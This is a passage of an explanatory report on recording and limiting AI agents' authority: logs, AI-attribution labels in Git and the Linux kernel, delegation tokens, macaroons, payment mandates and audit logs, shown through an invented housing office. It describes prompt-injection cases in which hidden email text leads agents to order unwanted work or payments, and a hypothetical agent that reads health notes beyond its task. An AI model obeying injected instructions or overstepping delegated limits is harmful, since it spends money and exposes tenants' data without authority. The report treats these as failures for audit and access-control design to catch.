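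| Full messages, prompts and the agent's steps | One year, or until any complaint ends | Complaints staff and auditors |
| Unused drafts and questions | Thirty days | The clerk who wrote them |

The instructions and settings rarely change and should contain little personal data, so the office can easily keep them for a long time. Without them, an auditor can learn almost nothing from "version 2.1" in a log. A complaint should automatically stop deletion, because a nightly script may otherwise erase the evidence before anyone reads the complaint.

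Redaction helps with the full messages. The office can replace names with codes and store the key separately. Redaction works less well on free text, since a remark about the only ground-floor flat with a wheelchair ramp identifies the tenant without naming them.

The office can also delete a text and keep its digest, a short string calculated from the text that changes if even one comma changes. If a tenant later produces her copy of a message, the office can calculate that copy's digest and compare it with the stored one to check that the agent received exactly those words. For short, predictable entries such as "approved", the office should add a secret random value before calculating the digest. Otherwise, an outsider could calculate the digest of each likely entry and see which one matches. Nobody can recover the text from the digest, so the method suits letters, which the tenant also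 has, much better than the agent's internal steps, which only the office held.

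## Recording AI's part in writing software

Programmers also use digests to protect a record of who changed what. Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that saves successive versions of a project's files. When programmers finish a change, they save it as a commit, which contains the new version, the author's name, the date and a short message about its purpose. Git identifies each commit by a digest that also covers the commit before it, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing the identifier of every later commit.

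Programmers have kept histories of this kind since the 1970s because their work depends on them. Two people cannot safely edit the same file without one, and when a program breaks, finding the change that caused the fault is often the quickest way to locate it. Many teams also require a second person to review each change. On sites such as GitHub, the author opens a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits, and the reviewers' comments stay attached to it.

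Git's "blame" command shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. Suppose the invented city's programmers keep the sorting agent's rules in a text file, and one line makes a heating request urgent only if the tenant reports less than 16 degrees. An auditor can use the command to find that a programmer lowered the number from 18 on 3 November 2026, with the message "Adjust heating threshold".

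The command can name the wrong author, because Git takes the name from the settings on the programmer's computer and does not check it unless the team requires signed commits. The command also shows only the latest change, so a commit that tidies the layout can hide an earlier, more important one. *Between the Commits* (2026) mentions this second problem in a standard research method that uses the command to trace bugs.

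### When the committer did not write the code

A coding agent edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. Suppose the city's programmer had typed "too many urgent heating jobs, please fix" and the agent had chosen 16 degrees. The commit would look the same as before, but the auditor could no longer rely on asking the programmer, who might not know why the agent chose 16 rather than 17.

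A programmer's instructions to an AI agent, and any alternatives the agent offered, are in the programmer's chat history, where colleagues cannot see them and they are easily lost. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) cites the term "intent debt" for the resulting gradual loss of the goals, limits and reasons behind a project's code.

### The Linux kernel's label

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried to solve part of this with a label. The kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed on the rules at a meeting in 2025, and Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, then drafted them. The original version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and its model version.

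It also barred AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. A contributor adds that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify it, and the person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

A change that Balaji (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch* proposed in April includes both lines. It fixes a script that checks contributions and was wrongly flagging the new label.

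| Part | Content | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Shashank Balaji, 16 April 2026 | Who sent the change |
| Message | The documentation mentions the label, but the script objects to it | The reason |
| Assisted-by | Claude:claude-4.6-sonnet | Which AI model helped |
| Acked-by | Rahul Bukte | Another developer approves |
| Signed-off-by | Shashank Balaji | Who answers for the change |
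| Files | One file, 91 lines added and 85 removed | What changed |

This is a better delegation record than most register entries because it gives a reason, a model version and a responsible person. It does not show what Balaji asked Claude to do or which of the 91 lines Claude wrote, and a signature does not prove that the signer read the code carefully.

The label soon lost detail. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a change by Christian Brauner that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. Brauner argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. The name may add little for someone reviewing a patch today, but if a model later proved to make a characteristic mistake, maintainers could have used the longer label to search for its commits. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer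 was removing the labels before accepting changes.

Others wanted to drop the label. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), one developer objected that the data was flawed and its purpose unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know when contributors used a language model, and that the label was already useful for many patches. Someone in the thread also asked how much help should count, since a contributor might let a model write a whole patch without reading it or might check every line. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a maintainer pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI and nobody can definitively prove that they did.

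In *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, Constantin (2026) noted in September that the label could show how much of the kernel came from AI, but nobody had published the count. A month later Levin, who had drafted the original rules, proposed dropping the label and included a count in his proposal. About 10 per cent of 18,533 commits carried the label, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the label. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that clear expectations about AI are useful even if some people disregard them.

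Maintainers had made the decision at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). By early November the request for the label was gone from the Linux kernel documentation, but the rule that only humans may sign off remained.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), on the personal blog LPAR, they want this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there when reviewing the patches, but Git does not store the email with the code, so someone tracing a fault years later would have to find it in a mailing-list archive. The blogger complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect.

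### How often the labels appear

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 86.9 per cent of the code repositories it examined had no guidelines on AI agents, though it looked only at the standard files for contributors. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one project with guidelines that require contributors to state whether AI wrote all of the code, wrote most of it, or did no more than offer suggestions. The study could not determine how often contributors follow such rules.

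Disclosure seems to be rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that the share of 2026 pull requests mentioning AI help was 0.43 per cent in the median quantum computing project and 4.56 per cent in the median of eight other scientific projects. All eight of the other projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, so the difference may reflect their rules more than their use of AI. One person can also distort a rate. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no AI co-author labels in 23,065 commits by students on a university course. Any students who disclosed AI use did so in ordinary prose.

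*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with 29.5 per cent of 14,300 commits explicitly crediting AI. However, 95 per cent of the commits in that sample mentioned an AI tool, often just as the subject of the work, as in "add Copilot support". The sample therefore cannot represent ordinary commits, and the figure does not show how often programmers disclose that they used AI.

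Researchers also miss labels that do exist. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: an agent's own account, a phrase in the commit message, a suffix on the author's name, and a settings file for the agent. They found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for the agent's account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. Some agents leave hardly any trace in commits. At the end of 2024, GitHub Copilot had settings files in 92,276 projects but left traces in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits.

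Labels can also vanish by accident. Many teams "squash" a pull request, merging its commits into one, and the labels survive only if the new commit message includes them, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) therefore treats its own counts as minimums. Labelling also depends on each tool's settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's users can replace its label with any text, Cursor's users can turn its label off, and Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's label in its code editor in three consecutive releases. A rise in labelled commits may therefore be due to a new default rather than more use of AI.

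A missing AI label is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. *AgenTag* (2026) examined a data set that sorts pull requests by who submitted them, and found that at least 5 per cent of those classed as human disclosed AI use in their text. An existing label is more reliable, but it is still only a declaration, and may refer to one corrected comment or to the whole change.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify agents' commits without labels. They removed the labels and trained detectors to pick out the agents' work. Agents had labelled 59 of every 1,000 commits in the test. The best detector flagged about 88 per 1,000. Agents had labelled 29 of these, and the other 59 were in the human group. Some of the flagged commits in the human group may have been unlabelled AI work, so the detector may be more accurate than measured, but nobody can check. It also relied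 heavily on the length of commit messages. In the typical project, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long and people's were 10, so a programmer could probably evade detection by shortening the message. The researchers conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first, but agents need to record their part when they make the commit.

The share of code that a company reports as written by AI depends on the same marking and on what the company counts. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, and a programmer deletes 400 of them and adds 200. AI wrote 83 per cent of all the lines produced but 75 per cent of those that remain. Without marks on individual lines, a company cannot calculate either figure. According to Slashdot, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has criticised developers for claiming that AI writes 99 per cent of their code.

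### Keeping the conversation beside the commit

Some tools record the agent's part while it works, so nobody has to remember to add a label. *Agent Trace* (2026), published by the company behind the Cursor code editor, is a draft open format for such records. In one implementation, documented on docs.rs, a record contains details of the code's version history and a list of files. For each file, it lists the conversations with the agent, along with the ranges of lines that came from each conversation and the type of contributor. In the city's rules file, the record would link the line containing "16" to one conversation.

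*Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that the format does not prescribe how to store the records. This makes the format easier for rival companies to adopt, but the link to a conversation is useful only while somebody keeps that conversation.

In *Shipping Message-level Attribution*, Cunniffe describes Git AI on behalf of the tool's makers. At first, Git AI recorded only the agent and model behind each line of code. It later began saving whole conversations, and it now links a line to the exact message, reasoning and actions that produced it. It stores the link in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit.

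Albu and colleagues object that a whole session may cover many unrelated tasks, while a single instruction may be as empty as "go ahead". Their own tool, Tracybot, tries to save the part of the conversation that explains one change:

1. It takes a snapshot of the files just before the agent edits them and another just after, so the difference is the agent's work.
2. It groups the instruction that led to the edit with the planning messages before it.
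3. When the programmer commits, it attaches a note that links the commit to the snapshots, and leaves out files that the programmer did not commit.
4. Anyone who later clicks on a line can read the conversation behind it, and any earlier conversations that changed the same line.

The grouping is partly guesswork. For Claude Code and Codex, the tool includes up to five earlier messages that changed no files. If the planning took eight messages, the tool would leave out the first three, which may well contain the goal.

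The tool also has to attribute lines that both an agent and a person have changed. It compares the old and new text and still credits the agent if they are similar enough. This works well when a programmer corrects the spacing, but a small edit can also change something important. If the agent had written the heating rule with 18 degrees and a person later changed it to 16, the texts would differ by only one number, and the tool could credit the agent with the person's decision.

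In a survey of 24 people, 21 rated Tracybot's grouping as a fairly clear way to show what the developer wanted. They judged it from screenshots without having used the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years' professional experience. Some warned that companies could use such records to monitor their programmers.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a conversation to keep. *Lore* (2026) proposes putting a structured account of each decision in the commit message, because later agents can read only a limited amount of text at once. Albu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a summary omits rejected options and the reasons for the choice. A team could do both, keeping the short account in the commit for daily use and storing the conversation for investigations.

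### Proving which program is running

A commit history describes source code, but the city's server runs a program made from that code in a step called a build. A technician might have installed last year's version, or an intruder might have changed the program during the build. A record of the build, called build provenance, can reveal either problem.

The in-toto project, which began at New York University, defines a common form for such records, called an attestation. It has these parts:

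- The subject is the file the attestation is about, with its digest.
- The predicate is the claim about that file. For a build, it covers the source code, the settings, the other software that went in, and the service that did the work.
- The predicate type tells software how to read the claim.
- The envelope holds all of this together with a digital signature.

To check the sorting program, the city's technicians calculate its digest and compare it with the one in the subject. They then check that the signature is valid and comes from a build service they trust, and look up the commit named in the predicate. If everything matches, the technicians have the service's signed statement that this program was built from the code with the 16-degree rule. The attestation doesn't prove that the rule is sensible, or that a person wrote it.

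How far to trust the claim depends on how easily someone could have forged it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that Google started, grades this on two scales, one for source code that goes up to Level 4 and one for builds that goes up to Level 3.

| Level | Build | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance, which may be incomplete or forged | The team uses version control |
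| 2 | A hosted service creates and signs the provenance | The system preserves the history and records how each version arose |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The system enforces the organisation's rules on every change |
| 4 | None | Two trusted people agree to every change |

The highest source level matters for AI-written code because a programmer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it counts as one person, so a second human still has to agree to the change.

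A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names each component in a program, its supplier and version, and the other components it needs. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, an organisation can search its lists instead of examining every system. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now also describe AI models, including their training data and intended use. A list is only its author's claim, and a signature proves who made it but not that it is accurate.

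A component list for the sorting agent could show that version 2.1 uses a different AI model from version 2.0. The list would need a date, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace the model without sending the city new software. A coding agent usually does not appear in the component list of a program it wrote, because the finished program contains no part of the agent.

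### Decision records

None of these proofs contains reasons. For those, many software teams write architecture decision records, a practice that the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record is a page or two about one important choice, and the team keeps it with the code. The city's record might read:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 14. Treat heating requests as urgent below 16 degrees |
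| Status | Accepted on 3 November 2026; supersedes record 9 |
| Context | At 18 degrees the agent marks 25 requests a day as urgent. Contractors can attend 15. |
| Decision | Lower the threshold to 16 degrees. |
| Consequences | About ten more tenants a day will wait up to four days, some of them elderly. |

When the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one "superseded by" the new number, without otherwise editing or deleting it. A reader can then follow the threshold from record 9 to record 14 and see what changed. The papers behind Robodebt gave Cabinet no such history.

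Writing down the consequences also shows who should make the decision. Leaving ten more tenants a day in the cold is a choice for the head of housing, even though "Adjust heating threshold" sounds technical. Nygard's form has no place for rejected alternatives or for a condition that would reopen the decision. MADR, a widely used later version, adds the alternatives, but the city would still have to add the condition, such as "reconsider when the third contractor starts in January".

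Tracybot can turn a saved conversation into a draft in the MADR format. It fills in the date, the agent, the commit, the request and the options the agent offered, and leaves the reasons and consequences for a person to write. This is sensible because an agent asked for reasons afterwards might give plausible ones that nobody had at the time.

The tool's automatic status labels are less convincing. It marks a decision "accepted" when the programmer commits the code and "superseded" once none of those lines remain. But a programmer can commit a rule that the head of housing never approved. And if the team rewrote the program in another language, the tool would mark the 16-degree policy "superseded" even though it still applied.

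### What other offices could borrow

An agent's instructions, spending limits and urgency rules are usually text, so the housing office could keep them in Git even if it writes no software. An auditor could then trace the 500-euro limit to the person who set it, as a programmer traces a line of code. The office could also copy the kernel's signing rule, so that an agent may draft a change to its own instructions but a named person has to sign it.

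The history of a program stays current because programmers build the program from the files they commit. But an office can change what an agent is allowed to do without recording the change in Git. A manager can phone a clerk and say that the agent should handle more expensive repairs from now on, or a technician can raise a limit on the supplier's settings page. The best remedy is to have the agent read its limits only from the file in Git, so that nobody can change a limit without recording it. This is impossible for settings that only the supplier controls.

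The kernel developers' experience shows the risk of relying on staff to declare their use of AI. Busy people forget to add a label, disagree about when it applies, or leave it off because they expect labelled work to get closer scrutiny. An office that wants to know which letters an AI system drafted should have the system mark them.

Review is harder to transfer because a programmer can read every changed line and run tests, but a head of housing who sees "18" become "16" learns little about how the change would affect tenants. The office could run the old and new rules on last month's requests and attach a list of the requests that would no longer be urgent. Before signing the change, the head of housing could read the message from a tenant whose living room was at 17 degrees.

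## Passing authority from a person to an agent

A signed file of rules shows what an agent is supposed to do, but the agent also needs access to the systems where it does the work. The invented city's agents cannot order a repair until the purchasing system accepts their requests. The quickest way to arrange this is to give the agents the head of housing's username and password.

### What the log shows when an agent borrows a login

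The purchasing system would then log every order as the head of housing's own. An auditor who asked who ordered a repair would get a wrong answer and see no sign of the error in the log. The agents would also get all the head of housing's powers, which might include approving repairs of up to 5,000 euros.

Using a borrowed password is a crude form of impersonation, as the term is used in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. When A impersonates B, a service cannot tell A's requests from B's. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and the service can see that A is acting for B.

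Impersonation can also cause mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens every record, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent writes a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard warning that the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

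Some organisations give their agents a service account, which is a login for software. This avoids blaming a person for what an agent did, but if three agents share the account, the logs don't show which one took each action, according to an article published by O'Reilly.

### Three tokens in place of a password

South and colleagues' alternative builds on two systems that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one service to use data held by another without sharing a password, as when a calendar reads travel plans from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login, in which an identity provider such as Google confirms who the person is. Both rely on tokens, small digital documents that a service accepts as evidence. The proposal uses three:

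| Token | What it contains | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The person's identity, as in an everyday login | The head of housing |
| Agent ID token | The agent's identifier and, if wanted, its abilities and limitations | Sorting agent, version 2.1 |
| Delegation token | References to the other two, the limits, an expiry date and the user's signature | Repairs up to 500 euros, until 28 February 2027 |

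The head of housing logs in, registers the agent with the identity provider and signs the delegation token. The agent presents the tokens to the purchasing system, which checks the signatures and the limits before accepting an order. Because the delegation token refers to one agent ID, for example by its digest, another agent cannot use it with its own ID.

The token would show who delegated authority, to which system and within what scope, and it can also include a summary of the agent's goal. Using it reduces the user's privacy, because the identity provider can see which services the agent visits and could build a profile of the user.

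### Turning an instruction into a limit

People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too imprecise to serve as the only control. Two readers can disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". Formal access rules are precise but tedious to write. Their solution is to let a language model do the drafting:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the folders about "projectAlpha", but not the financial ones.
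2. The model turns this into formal rules that list the permitted folders and explicitly exclude one called "financials2023".
3. The user checks the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so the agent cannot open the financial folder even if a malicious document leads it to try. The method works better for resources than for tasks, because software can list folders more easily than it can define "draft a financial report".

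The same method can work between agents. If a project agent asks an accounting agent for figures, the accounting agent replies with the limits as it understands them, such as read-only access to two columns of one data set. The user or the project agent approves these limits before the work starts.

The user's check is the weak point, because a long list of rules is hard to compare with a short instruction, and people who receive many such requests start approving them without reading. The list also becomes outdated. If somebody creates a folder called "budget2027" inside the project, the rule that excludes "financials2023" doesn't cover it. South and colleagues left testing the accuracy of the translation to later work.

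### How a token records a chain

When the sorting agent passes a job on, the ordering agent needs a token too. Under the token exchange standard, the requesting program sends the existing token to an authorisation server, together with a token that identifies the new agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token with a narrower scope. In the housing office, the new token might look like this:

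| Part | Content | May the purchasing system base its decision on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Head of housing | Yes |
| Current actor | Ordering agent | Yes |
| Earlier actor | Sorting agent | No |
| Scope | Ordering repairs | Yes |

The standard nests the actors' entries, so the entry for the ordering agent contains the entry for the sorting agent. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

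Jones and colleagues state that earlier actors are "informational only". The standard does not require those actors to sign their steps, and it does not define how a service should check them. The purchasing system therefore has only the authorisation server's record of the sorting agent's involvement. If access depended on that record, a false entry could let someone in. The city also requires the sorting agent or a clerk to approve each order, but it cannot enforce this rule by looking for the sorting agent's name in the chain.

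A system can follow the standard without recording an agent. If the requesting program sends only the head of housing's token, the new token identifies only the head of housing, which is impersonation again. Even when the program identifies the agent, the server can leave the agent out of the new token.

An optional field in the record names in advance who may act for the subject. The server could then reject an ordering agent that came with a software update if nobody had named it.

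Several proposals from 2026 would make the chain more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the chain. Some disclose the whole chain to each service, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for actors, because existing specifications have no consistent way to represent them or show their types. Both are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after about six months unless renewed.

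### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

Token exchange needs a server at every hand-over. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of limits called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that calculates a digest from a text and a secret key. If K is a key that only the purchasing system knows, then:

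- sig_0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
- sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i−1), caveat_i)

Each signature serves as the key for the next one, and the macaroon contains only the last. Its holder can therefore add another caveat. To remove one, the holder would need the signature before it, which nobody can work out from the later signature.

The purchasing system starts from K, repeats the calculation for every caveat and compares the result with the signature it has received. It then checks that the order satisfies all the caveats. If an agent adds "up to 900 euros" after "up to 500 euros", both limits apply, so the order still cannot exceed 500 euros.

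### The housing office's chain

Suppose the purchasing system creates a macaroon with the identifier "delegation 2026-14" and gives it to the head of housing, who passes a narrower one to the sorting agent. In January the sorting agent approves a boiler repair for 450 euros and asks the ordering agent to arrange it.

| Holder | Caveat added before the holder receives it | Signature |
|---|---|---|
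| Head of housing | Repairs up to 5,000 euros | sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, caveat_1) |
| Sorting agent | City-owned flats; listed contractors; up to 500 euros; until 28 February 2027 | sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, caveat_2) |
| Ordering agent | Request 4417 only; up to 450 euros; until 15 January 2027 | sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, caveat_3) |

The contractor then quotes 480 euros, and the ordering agent submits an order for that amount. The purchasing system recalculates sig_3 and finds that the macaroon is genuine, but it refuses the order because the sorting agent had approved only 450 euros. The head of housing's limit would have allowed the order.

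The ordering agent cannot get around this by deleting its own caveat, because it would need sig_2, which the sorting agent did not pass on. It has to go back to the sorting agent, which can approve 480 euros and create a new macaroon. If the quote had been 520 euros, the sorting agent could not have approved it, and a clerk would have had to decide.

This arrangement is flawed because the sorting agent must hold purchasing authority to pass it on, so it could place orders itself. The O'Reilly article recommends a stricter division of authority. In its example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make it. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. Each agent needs only confirmation that the request came from someone entitled to make it.

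Macaroons can do this with a third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. The head of housing could give the macaroon directly to the ordering agent, but make it valid only with proof from the repairs system that the sorting agent or a clerk has approved the request. This fits the office's own rule better, and means a person has authorised the ordering agent.

Macaroons are better for controlling access than for recording delegation. Only the purchasing system can verify them, because only it knows the key K, so an auditor has to trust its result. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that would avoid this. The caveats also don't identify who added them unless someone includes that in the text.

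To cap total spending as well, the purchasing system would have to keep its own running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a research system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and earlier actions.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed limits to shopping. According to AP2's introduction, today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, so they cannot show whether a person authorized an agent to make a particular purchase.

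The first version used three signed documents, called mandates, according to the news article *Agents of Commerce*. The newer AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is not present at the purchase, the process is as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the user approves them on a screen run by conventional software rather than a language model. The resulting "open" mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
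2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the order against the limits. They return receipts that record either acceptance or an error.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user allowed and what the agent bought. Most purchase records contain less, but the specification does not say how long anyone must keep the mandates and receipts. To prevent one permission from covering several purchases, it forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. The agent is responsible for following this rule, even though the mandates are supposed to restrain it.

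The current specification does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another. The housing office's ordering agent could buy under a mandate from the head of housing, but the sorting agent would have no standard way to pass on its own mandate.

### Checking authority at the moment of use

The contents of a signed token are fixed. If the head of housing loses the power to approve repairs in June, a token signed in March still looks the same. *Overlaying Governance*, by two researchers at Huawei, therefore proposes looking up authority in a live graph each time an agent acts. To let an agent open a document, the software must find three things:

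- a person who may open the document;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent;
- an active session for the agent in the right part of the organisation.

If someone removes any of these, the next check fails. In one of the paper's examples, a document contains a hidden instruction to publish a project's code. The agent reading it has permission only to read documents, so the software refuses any attempt to publish. A different agent could publish the code only under a separate delegation.

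The graph can also express conditions that ordinary tokens handle poorly. The head of housing could let the sorting agent work only while a clerk is on duty, or forbid the ordering agent to delegate any further. The city could require two of three managers to approve a delegation. The basic model cannot count approvals, so another trusted component has to confirm them before the delegation enters the graph.

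The researchers timed these checks in 13 artificial scenarios modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest contained about 786,000 relations, such as "this user may view this folder". Even there, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. This seems fast enough for office work. The tests did not examine whether real agents stayed within their limits. The paper proves mathematically that the software cannot authorise an agent without a suitable person, chain and session. This protects the city only if its graph is accurate and every action goes through the check.

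*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the organisation's own delegation record. The paper describes a design but does not test it, and was written by executives of ChainIT, a company that sells such systems. In this design, the organisation keeps a versioned record of who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long, much like a register of delegation instruments. Each grant to an agent names the person who made it and the version of the record that allowed it. It also states the permitted purpose and trading partners, the limits per transaction and in total, and whether the agent may delegate further.

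Each change creates a new entry, so an auditor can find out what the agent was allowed to do on any past date. The system checks the current record before each payment. A cut in the head of housing's spending power would therefore apply to the agents at once, even if nobody remembered that they existed. This is an advantage over a signed token, provided somebody updates the organisation's record.

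Agents act alone within set limits, and a person must approve anything beyond them, such as a payment to a new recipient. The approval covers a digest of the exact transaction, so it is no longer valid if someone changes the account number afterwards. The system also reserves the money before it allows a payment. Otherwise, if two requests for 500 euros arrived together when only 500 euros remained in the budget, the system could approve both.

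### What organisations can use today

Most of these mechanisms are still proposals:

| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth permissions and cloud providers' access rules | In use |
| Token exchange with nested actors | Published standard; naming the agent is optional |
| Macaroons | Published design with a prototype; versions for agents are research proposals |
| AP2's mandates | Published specification, version 0.2 |
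| South and colleagues' delegation token | Proposal |
| Checkable actor chains | Internet-Drafts |
| Live graph of delegations | Tested on artificial data |
| Blackburn and colleagues' authority record | Vendor's design |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, finds that the access controls of Amazon, Google and Microsoft come closest to checking each action. They can restrict an agent to certain kinds of tool, which would keep the ordering agent out of the payroll system. They do not record which task justifies an action or what the human sponsor delegated, or check whether the action is safe given what the agent has just read.

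The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also relies on OAuth. According to the O'Reilly article, OAuth was designed for a person who clicks "Allow" and a single program that receives a token. If that program passes the task on, the next agent either reuses the token, which gives it more authority than it needs, or has no token and leaves no record of the hand-over. The article's author is developing a rival, the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each hand-over adds a narrower permission to a chain of tokens, but concedes that no such approach has been widely adopted.

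An office can stop sharing passwords without waiting for these standards. It can give each agent its own account and spending limit, and record who requested the account. The purchasing log would then at least distinguish the sorting agent from the ordering agent and both from the head of housing.

### Permission without purpose

A job that nobody wanted can pass all these checks. Suppose a tenant forwards an email with a hidden line of text that asks for a hallway to be repainted for 440 euros. The sorting agent mistakes the line for a repair request and approves it. The ordering agent then places the order, with genuine signatures and within every limit. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

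*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar failure. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, one of the emails requests a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller, but it cannot detect that the user only wanted a summary.

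Recording the purpose in the token could help. The O'Reilly article contrasts reading a report to summarise it for the finance director with reading the same report to send figures to an outside charting service. The agent and the data are the same, and a permission to read the report covers both uses, but the risk is very different. South and colleagues' token can include a summary of the goal, and Blackburn and colleagues make the purpose part of every grant.

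Services have no widely adopted vocabulary for stating the purpose of a permission, so a purchasing system that received "keep tenants warm" could not determine which orders to refuse. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a token contain structured details of a single transaction. PAuth, a research system, derives a narrow permission for each part of a task from the user's words, though a manipulated instruction could still produce a permission that is too broad.

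A purpose is most useful when software can compare it with something outside the token. Given "Request 4417", the purchasing system can look up the tenant, the address and the reported fault, and could refuse to send a painter to repair a boiler. If the agent writes its own purpose in free text, the entry is only a declaration, like the Linux kernel's label for AI help. Even with a good reference, the system would not catch the hallway job if the sorting agent had already created a request for it.

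The purpose of a task also differs from the reason for delegating it. "Repair the boiler, request 4417" gives the reason for the order, but not why software approved it instead of a clerk. That explanation belongs in the impact assessment, which an auditor can find if the office files it under the macaroon's identifier, "delegation 2026-14".

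## Reconstructing what an agent did and under whose authority

An auditor can use the identifier "delegation 2026-14" to find the office's papers, but can use it to find the agent's actions only if the logs contain it too. Ordinary logs record who acted, on what and when. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that the same log can fit several incompatible accounts of which action belonged to which delegation.

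### Two tasks in one log

Suppose the head of housing gives the sorting agent two tasks on the same morning. Task A is to rank heating complaints. For this the agent may read tenants' health notes, but it may not send anything outside the city. Task B is to report boiler faults to the manufacturer. For this it may write to the manufacturer, but it may not open health notes. The agent switches between the tasks, and an auditor later finds five entries:

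| Time | Logged action | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads request 4417 | Task A | Task A |
| 9:01 | Reads the boiler's service history | Task B | Task B |
| 9:02 | Reads the health note for the same flat | Task A | Task B |
| 9:03 | Moves request 4417 up the queue | Task A | Task A |
| 9:04 | Sends a fault report to the manufacturer | Task B | Task B |

The log is accurate and identical under both accounts. In the first, the agent kept to its limits. In the second, it opened a health note for a task that did not permit this, two minutes before writing to an outside company, so the report may mention the tenant's illness.

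A log records the actions, the links between them, and details such as the user and the tool. It does not record which delegation each action belongs to, and nothing it records depends on that. Any assignment of actions to delegations is therefore consistent with the same log, so nobody can determine the correct one from the log alone. Five actions can be divided between two tasks in 2^5 = 32 ways, or 30 if each task gets at least one action.

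Most of the 30 are silly, and an auditor would dismiss them. But dismissing the second account because task B did not allow reading health notes would be a mistake. That assumes the agent stayed within its limits, which is what the audit should check.

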